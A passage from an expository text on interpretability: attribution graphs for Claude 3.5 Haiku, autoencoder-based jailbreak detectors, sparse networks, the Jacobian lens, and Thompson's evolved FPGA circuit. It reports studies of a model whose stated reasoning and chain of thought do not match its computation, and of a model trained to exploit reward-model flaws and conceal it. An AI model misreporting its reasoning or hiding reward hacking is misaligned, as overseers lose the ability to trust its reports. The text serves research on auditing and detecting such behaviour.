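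loss = sum over layers of |y − ŷ|² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × w × a)

Here y is a layer's real output, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, a is a feature's activation, w is the overall size of its outgoing weights, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

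The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any one word. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it left out much of what the units do.

The team also replaced the units of a smaller, 18-layer model with features and ran this replacement model from start to finish. It predicted the same next word as the original 50% of the time. The test used only passages where the original predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is not an acceptable explanation of it.

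The researchers therefore made a separate, corrected version for each prompt. They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original model's, and they copied the original's attention patterns instead of explaining them. These corrections force the new version to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still compute that output differently.

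From this version they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to what. Its points are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each arrow's strength is the activation at its start multiplied by the weight linking the two points. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph can't show where they came from.

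Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the points and arrows that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and another from "capital" to features that promote naming a capital, and the two met at "Austin". It also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine a real inference with a memorised association. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and activated California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model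 then answered "Sacramento".

This is the same kind of evidence as the ablations of the modular addition network. It is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but weaker evidence about the rest of the graph. The penalty may even make some graphs misleading. A feature can contribute directly to later layers, so a transcoder can sometimes use fewer active features by describing a calculation with several steps as a few direct connections.

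### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One works out the approximate size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to one for a sum near 92. Another path deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Near 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95, and that is the model's answer. (Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.)

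The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in an addition table that a child has memorised. The model needs such entries because a single feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Together, those two totals contain the same contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also switch on for at least one of the latter, even though neither sum is 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore make mistakes if it took its input directly from the two numbers, so the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

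The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the 6 at the end of 36, the model confidently answered 98, as if it kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 at the end of 59 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. So the separation into paths is well supported, but the researchers can't predict every answer from it.

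The same table entry is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An engineer who had studied the entry only in sums would not have known that changing it could also change the years the model predicts in citations.

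Other research describes language models as adding by rotation on several circles at once, the same method the modular addition networks use. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found show this method at high and low precision. That is possible, since a circle with ten positions can keep track of last digits. But some of the features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit that description.

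### What the model said about its method

The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation showed the same parallel features as before and no carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating training texts in which people explained their own methods. It learned to add because getting the next word right reduced the loss, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its method. So the reply correctly describes a method that the model didn't use. MYCIN, by contrast, took its answers to WHY and HOW from its rules and a record of which ones it had applied.

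A similar problem affects the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many language models produce before an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to reach those too. But on an easier problem with the square root of 64, the model worked out 8 correctly whatever they suggested. Written reasoning is therefore only partial evidence of how a model reached an answer, though readers can test it by changing the prompt.

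### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues judge, without a measured score, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those examples they found only a small part of what the model was doing.

When a graph is readable, a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. This is much faster than the work on modular addition, but somebody has to train the transcoder first, which is expensive. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

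The biggest known gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. They show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. In the cosine problem, for example, they show that the model used the suggested answer, but not why it attended to the suggestion.

### Are the features useful?

A team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task instead of judging whether their features looked sensible. In results from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect when a user was asking Gemma 2, one of Google's language models, for something harmful. Their tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and some were of kinds the detectors had not been trained on.

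The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations trained on labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used the single best feature from an autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

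In another test, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

The features helped reveal mistakes in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a detector could have used these differences as a shortcut. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a good alternative. After these and similar findings, the DeepMind team made research on improving autoencoders a lower priority but kept autoencoders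 as one tool among others.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the jailbreak test had not measured what it seemed to. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's features might not make a better detector, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. His argument seems right about the detectors, but it doesn't explain why probes did worse on the rebuilt activations.

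Marks thinks interpretability is most useful where people can't collect the data that would separate a good cue from a bad one. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem, since they had no records of asthma patients who stayed at home. In one of Marks's examples, a model predicts people's professions from short biographies, and gender and profession are correlated in the training data. His team removed the model's reliance on gender by switching off the features that seemed to represent it, without using any examples that broke the correlation. But deleting words such as "she" from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the example less impressive, but he still expects the approach to matter for harder cases, where there are no obvious words to delete.

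### Networks with most weights removed

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read in the first place, as Rudin recommends. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, so unrelated features have fewer chances to mix.

For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. Disabling the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the network depended on it.

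In one task, the network has to end quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. Some units detect quotation marks, and others distinguish single marks from double ones. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the network outputs a matching mark. A person can follow each step in the weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can state and check the meaning of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks. This was not true of the ordinary networks tested. In an ordinary network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

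The main drawback is that a sparse network needs much more computing to match an ordinary one. The OpenAI researchers therefore also tried to link a sparse network to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse network together with "bridges", which convert each network's activations into the other's, so that a mixture of layers from both can still predict text. People could then study the sparse network to learn about the ordinary one. But the two networks may reach the same output in different ways, which is also a problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model.

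### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked only for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, instead of trying to list all of the model's features.

For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would change the activations in the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged these slopes over many positions in 1,000 texts:

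J = average slope of the final activations with respect to this layer's activations

word scores = U × (J × h)

Here h is the list of activations a researcher wants to read, and U is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each word. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Heat maps of X-rays also use slopes, but for one image at a time. Averaging the slopes over many texts removes effects specific to a single context. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes, and it produces a ranked list of words.

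Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model. When they asked it to count to five, the lens showed words the model didn't write, such as "halfway" and "done". In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7.

They also changed these activations to see what depended on them. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model then gave French as the passage's language and the franc, instead of the peseta, as the country's currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. When they suppressed the activations that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently and, according to Anthropic, could recall simple facts, but it had difficulty with more complicated reasoning.

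The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of whatever enters a shared "workspace" in the brain. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, discuss the comparison with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They connect it to the model's account of carrying the 1. People, too, can report slow, deliberate reasoning better than automatic processing, for which they often invent explanations. If Claude adds two-digit numbers automatically, its method may never reach the part of its activity that it can report. They add that this isn't yet well documented. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a different model from the one that added 36 and 59.

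The lens leaves out most of what happens in a model, since the activations it reads account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. It can only find concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. But it seems to work on other models. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

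### Hopes and doubts

Optimists about this research can point to its rapid progress. In 2022 superposition was a hypothesis supported by a toy model. Three years later researchers could change a commercial model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by altering an intermediate step they had identified. Lindsey and colleagues expected better methods to replace their own, and the lens, which several of them helped develop, is already a very different tool.

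The optimists also have some evidence that these tools can reveal what a model leaves out of its answers. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about themselves. The team found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 cases when the same questions appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This is impressive, although the team knew about the hidden goal before they looked for it.

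Sceptics reply that the features may not be the model's real parts. Smith and colleagues doubt that autoencoders have found a true set of concepts, and they aren't sure that one exists. They argue that if the features were close to the truth, it should be easy to find tasks where using them beats a simple method, and so far it hasn't been. They expect the same to be true of transcoders. On this view, autoencoders and transcoders sort activations into groups, which can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them.

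Marks agrees with much of this description but is less troubled by it, because he never expected a complete account. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Whether an approximate account is enough depends on what people want to use it for. An engineer who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer can use an imperfect graph to form a hypothesis, then test it on the model. A regulator who wants assurance that a model has no hidden bias needs something close to a complete account, and nobody has one for a large model.

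Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety audits. They say their method has a very significant chance of missing a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing should reduce suspicion only a little. If the bank used a language model to read mortgage applications, an auditor might find a feature for an applicant's race and show that suppressing it changed the decisions. That would be strong evidence against the bank, but failing to find such a feature would do little to clear it.

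## A circuit evolved on a chip

A trained network is a long calculation, so copying its weights to another computer gives the same answers, apart from rounding. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a chip. A file of 1,800 bits contained all the circuit's settings, but the same file could produce different behaviour on another chip, or on the same chip at a lower temperature.

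Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuit people can change by writing new settings into its memory. His chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function, such as AND, from the signals of its four neighbours, or pass a signal straight from one neighbour to another. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each of these 100 cells has 18 bits of settings, so the number of possible configurations has 542 digits.

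The circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Many people thought the task was impossible. An engineer would normally use a clock, a component that ticks at a fixed rate, and count the ticks in each wave. Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but the input stays high for 50 microseconds at 10 kHz and 500 microseconds at 1 kHz. Even a signal passing through all 100 cells in a row would come out within half a microsecond, a hundredth of the shorter pulse.

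### Five thousand generations

The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the real chip, then played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, and the top string produced, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover happened 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

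The fitness function was:

fitness = 1/10 × |k1 × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k2 × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

Each reading is the output voltage added up over one burst. The constants, k1 = 1/30730.746 and k2 = 1/30527.973, correct for a small effect of frequency on the measurements. Without them, a circuit that simply connected the input to the output scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck there.

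The formula gives partial credit, so a circuit whose output is high 80% of the time for one tone and 30% of the time for the other scores about half as much as a perfect one. Thompson's earlier experiments, in which he scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, had failed. The vertical bars mean that it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output.

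The table shows the output of the best circuit at several stages.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly copies the input | Roughly copies the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly copies the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
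| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

Rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. Testing 50 circuits for 5,000 generations at five seconds each takes about 14.5 days, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. The search took none of Thompson's time because he worked on something else while it ran, but finding out how the circuit worked took far more effort.

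The circuit was already behaving strangely at generation 220, when its output had a ripple too fast for the chip's gates to produce by switching between 0 and 1. By generation 2,550, Thompson writes, the waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that give every gate time to settle at one of these extremes, so they can treat the chip as a machine that handles only zeros and ones. The fitness function did not reward circuits for following those rules.

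### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half the cells and wires were on such a path. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could hold at a constant 0 or 1 without affecting the circuit's behaviour. He called this form of ablation clamping. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it, tested the circuit, and released the cell if the circuit did worse.

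Some cells in the top left corner were hard to assess because clamping any one of them did too little harm for the test to detect, though clamping them all did noticeable harm. Thompson checked these cells by watching the output on a screen for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. A researcher who removes small cues from an X-ray one at a time has the same difficulty.

In the end, 32 cells remained. A few had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson clamped them. Clamping those in the top left corner had a small effect, either adding some unwanted pulses or slightly delaying the output's changes. Clamping one at the bottom right had a severe effect, even though Thompson clamped only the cell's own function, whose result was not routed anywhere. He left in place the two working connections that ran across the cell.

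Thompson inferred that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He suggested that the route could be the chip's shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he couldn't tell which from this experiment.

### Temperature and a new position

The circuit also handled tones that were not used during its evolution. At the usual temperature, any frequency above about 4.5 kHz gave a steady 5 volts, and any below about 1.6 kHz gave a steady 0 volts. In between, the output flickered, and it was high more of the time as the frequency rose.

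Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. The circuit worked perfectly between about 26°C and 36°C, the temperature range during its evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the high tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the low tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on how fast its components charged and switched, which varies with temperature.

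Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The string that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of perfect fitness. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit for the new region. When he moved this population back to the original region, the string that had been best in the new region did worse, but another worked perfectly.

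At the original testing speed, 100 generations take about seven hours, so a manufacturer could in principle adapt the circuit to each chip overnight. But every chip would then contain a slightly different circuit that somebody had to check. Thompson preferred to evolve one circuit that worked everywhere, by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. He thought this was possible but not guaranteed, because no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions. He later built equipment along these lines, called the Evolvatron. Other Sussex researchers evolved circuits that worked in several areas of another kind of chip, an array of individual transistors.

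### How the circuit measured a pulse

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much closer examination of the circuit. They wanted to know whether engineers could ever rely on such a circuit, since one that passes a five-second test might still fail suddenly after a month.

They began by treating every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drawing the logic diagram. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with loops that fed signals back to where they had started. Such loops break the rules of digital design, so the diagram was unlikely to capture everything the circuit did. But it showed that whenever the input was high, the loops in A and B would stop.

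A made-up loop with a single gate shows why. Suppose the gate outputs 1 only if the input and the gate's own previous output are both 0. While the input is 1, the output is 0 whatever it was before, so the loop stops. When the input falls to 0, the loop restarts: the output becomes 1, which feeds back and makes it 0, which makes it 1 again, and so on every few nanoseconds.

In Thompson's circuit, all the loops in A and B stopped within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Part C was a loop that could hold a value, and its value was the circuit's output. That value also stayed constant during the pulse.

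Thompson and Layzell then tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. They found that the circuit measured how long the input stayed high. It gave the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse. How long the input stayed low did not affect the output.

Oddly, the circuit appeared to do nothing during a pulse, yet its response afterward depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Nothing in the logic diagram could record how long the input had been high, because the circuit's state there is the same after 50 microseconds as after 500, just as the one-gate loop stays at 0 either way.

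Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. Chips of this type draw most of their power when their internal voltages change, and this chip's power consumption fell to the resting level during a pulse. They also routed signals from inside the circuit to external pins, one at a time. This sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. They saw no activity in these signals during a pulse. Very short spikes might have escaped this check, so they built a spike detector out of two spare cells, and it detected none.

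They also tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. A computer simulation with many different delays and stray capacitances failed to distinguish the pulses, as did a version built from separate small chips that imitated the FPGA's gates and relative delays. The circuit therefore seemed to depend on a property of the FPGA itself that neither copy included.

Thompson and Layzell used the search's record of its generations to go back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell didn't use. So the change that first made the circuit sensitive to the length of a pulse didn't show up in the digital description.

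The final circuit worked in a similar way. When a pulse ended, part A began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depended on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turned this brief difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage in detail and reproduced it in simulation.

The circuit depended on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C, which also explained why the grey cells mattered. The grey cells were all next to those connections or part of them, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with these cells in the real circuit. They seem to have fine-tuned the timing of signals passing nearby.

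Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of the pulse set the starting state of part A. They ruled out continuing activity in the circuit, gates stuck temporarily between 0 and 1, and heat from the circuit itself. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they had not confirmed it.

They still had a useful answer to their original question. The whole circuit returned to a fixed logical state every time the input went high. Apart from the small unexplained effect, it started afresh with each wave, so faults were very unlikely to build up over weeks and then appear without warning. An engineer could have some confidence in the circuit's long-term behaviour without knowing how it kept time.

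### Corrections to the popular story

The circuit became famous, and many accounts of it exaggerate what the experiments found. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that the circuit used 37 cells, five of them disconnected, and that disabling any one of these five stopped it from telling the tones apart. Thompson found that it used 32 cells, and that most of the disconnected ones had only small effects. The article says that the disconnected cells "most likely" acted through magnetic fields, and that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked". Thompson and Layzell had published an explanation of most of the circuit eight years earlier.

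*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a scholarly collection of anecdotes, presents electromagnetic coupling as an established fact, but Thompson had offered it as one of two possible mechanisms. The later analysis found that the grey cells affected delays but did not establish the physical mechanism. It could have been electromagnetic, but nobody measured a magnetic field.

Just outside the ten-degree range, the evolved circuit made occasional errors, and the frequencies it separated moved up or down. An ordinary digital circuit typically behaves the same until it is close to its limits, then fails abruptly. According to the same collection, the evolved circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory, but that is roughly right only for perfect performance.

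These accounts are also wrong about which part of the circuit remained unexplained. Thompson and Layzell largely explained the disconnected cells, but they couldn't explain how the connected circuit kept a trace of how long a pulse had lasted.

Another circuit from the same research did use radio waves. Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the winning circuit had no internal loops of the right frequency. Instead, it picked up a signal from a nearby computer and passed it on to the measuring instrument. Someone could study every component of this circuit without finding the source of the signal, because the source was outside the circuit.

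### Outside the digital description

Engineers can understand large circuits because they design them to be understandable. Thompson describes how they break a circuit into parts, limit how the parts affect each other, and then do the same at the next level up. A clock is one of these limits, since it makes every part wait until the others have settled. Because they design this way, engineers consider only a small share of the circuits a chip could hold. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) argue in *Explorations in design space* that evolutionary search can reach some of the others, which may include better designs.

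Thompson's search had none of these limits. The fitness function measured the voltage at one pin of a physical chip, so any property of the chip that improved the output could raise the score, including stray capacitance, interference between neighbouring cells, and small differences between regions. The digital description deliberately leaves out these properties because it is only meant to be accurate for circuits that follow the design rules.

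This makes the circuit opaque in a different way from a neural network. Researchers who have a network's weights have everything that determines its answers, but they still have to make sense of it. The circuit's behaviour depends partly on the silicon, so the 1,800 bits are not a complete description of what determines it. Creel's idea of run transparency, knowing what happened on a particular occasion with particular hardware, is usually a minor concern for software but is essential for this circuit. Writing down the physics in full would be impractical. Thompson points out that it would take linked equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved.

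Thompson claimed that the circuit used far less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. The claim is plausible, since the circuit had only 32 working cells and no clock. But it worked reliably only on one region of one chip, so it would not make a good product. The experiment is better evidence that a search can find effects people don't know about than that search is a good way to build tone detectors.

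An engineer could avoid the problem by testing candidates in a digital simulation, which doesn't model stray capacitance, or by allowing only circuits that follow the design rules. Either would rule out the effect that made this circuit possible, and people could analyse the result with ordinary methods.

### Why such experiments became rare

Thompson's chip belonged to the XC6200 series, which Xilinx soon stopped making. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, consider this the main reason researchers largely gave up on such experiments for nearly twenty years. The series was unusual because Xilinx had published what every configuration bit did. Manufacturers later kept this information secret and encrypted the configuration files, partly to protect their customers' designs. Without knowing what the bits do, a researcher can't safely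 let an algorithm change them directly.

Others blame the length of the experiments and the difficulty of scaling them up to larger tasks. These explanations seem compatible, since a group that had already spent weeks evolving one tone detector would have had little reason to figure out an undocumented chip just to evolve a slightly larger detector.

In 2015, programmers presented a reverse-engineered description of the configuration files for a cheap chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve a circuit that produced pulses at a set frequency. The circuit reached the target, though its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. They then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several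 orders of magnitude before the output stopped. When they chilled the chip to 7°C, the circuit didn't work until the chip had warmed up several minutes later.

This result covers one circuit and three other chips, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But it suggests that modern chips still differ enough for an evolved circuit to depend on the differences. In a simpler test that supports this, the same team loaded an oscillator they had designed by hand onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. The variation also slows research, because a team can't speed up a search by testing candidates on several supposedly identical chips at once.

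*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment on an iCE40 and evolved a new tone discriminator. Its setup could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as earlier approaches. Speed matters because one experiment can take 250,000 reconfigurations, as Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) note in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*. Their method shortens the configuration files, which would save more than 11 hours over such a run. Repeating the experiment doesn't explain how Thompson's circuit kept time, though, because a new search on different silicon may well find a different method.

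*Evolution in Materio* describes a genetic search that produced a tone discriminator, loosely based on Thompson's, in liquid crystal instead of a grid of logic cells. It separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz, though not every attempt succeeded. Other researchers evolve circuits without a clock but change only the logical function of each cell. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes one such experiment on a modern Xilinx chip that can switch these functions quickly. Without that feature, each change would have required recompiling the configuration, which could take hours or days.

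*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) cites Thompson's work as a forerunner but returns to strict logic and replaces the evolutionary search with a trained transformer that adjusts a circuit's gates, including to repair faults. Because the finished circuit consists of ordinary Boolean gates, engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that it meets its specification, even if nobody understands how the transformer chose the gates. No such proof would have been possible for Thompson's circuit, because its logic diagram couldn't account for what it did.

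## Cellular automaton rules found by a genetic algorithm

Thompson's circuit depended on physical effects that its logic diagram left out. A cellular automaton has no such hidden part. A few lines of code simulate it exactly, and the same starting state always gives the same result, but it can still be very hard to work out what the automaton will do.

The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The two ends of the row join, so every cell has neighbours on both sides. All the cells update at the same time in each step, and a cell's new value depends only on its present value and those of a few cells on either side.

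In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute used a genetic algorithm to look for rules that would turn a whole row of cells to 1 if most of them started as 1, and otherwise to 0 (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996, *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*). The row had 149 cells, an odd number, so there could be no ties. An ordinary program would count the 1s, but no cell can hold a count, and the rules could use only three neighbours on each side.

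The obvious rule is that each cell copies the majority around it. With only one neighbour on each side, that rule has eight entries:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take this row of eleven cells, with five 1s and six 0s:

1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0

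The third cell and its neighbours read 101, so it becomes 1. The eighth cell and its neighbours read 010, so it becomes 0. The other nine keep their values, which gives:

1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0

Now every cell agrees with at least one neighbour, so no cell changes after this. The row should have turned to all 0s but is stuck. The same thing happens with three neighbours on each side. When Mitchell's group tested that version on 10,000 random rows, it got none of them right.

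### A program of 128 bits

With three neighbours on each side, a rule has to give a new value for every pattern of seven cells. There are 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Here is one of the best the search found, with each character standing for four bits:

0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F

Those 32 characters are the whole program, and anyone can look up any entry. The second character, 5, stands for the bits 0101, which are the new values for the patterns 0000100, 0000101, 0000110 and 0000111. So when the seven cells read 0000101, the middle one becomes 1, even though five of the seven are 0. It is hard to see from the table why that would help identify the row's majority value.

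A cell can affect others at most three places away in one step, so a signal needs about 25 steps to reach the far side of the row. By then, many table entries have been applied to one another's results. A few facts can be read directly from the table, such as that 63 of its 128 entries are 1s. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* (2001) proves that a perfect rule would need equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but about 7% of all possible tables meet this condition, so it hardly narrows the search.

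### What the search found

The genetic algorithm started with 100 random tables. In each generation it tested every table on 100 new starting rows. A table's fitness was the share of those rows that reached the right answer within about 300 steps. Unlike Thompson's fitness function, this one gave no partial credit. The 20 fittest tables survived unchanged. Crossover between random pairs of them produced the other 80, and mutation flipped about two bits in each of these. A run usually lasted 100 generations, and the group did 300 runs.

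The proportion of 1s in the starting rows was spread evenly from none to all. Rows made by tossing a coin for each cell are much harder, since the number of 1s is between 69 and 80 in about two thirds of them. The search rarely made progress when it had to start with coin-toss rows, so the group used them only to test the finished rules, 10,000 at a time.

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, sort the results into three types. In 11 runs, the best rules gave nearly every row the same answer. In 280 runs, they expanded blocks. One such rule turns the row to 0 unless it contains a run of at least seven 1s, in which case that run spreads until it fills the row. The remaining nine runs produced something more sophisticated. (An earlier paper on the experiments counts seven.)

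Block-expanding rules use a run of seven 1s as a sign that a row is mostly 1s. Rows with more 1s are more likely to contain such a run, so these rules reached a fitness of about 0.9. But this shortcut works only for rows of about the right length. A row of 149 coin tosses has about a 44% chance of containing a run of seven 1s, while a row of 999 has about a 98% chance, so the rule would output 1 for almost every row of 999.

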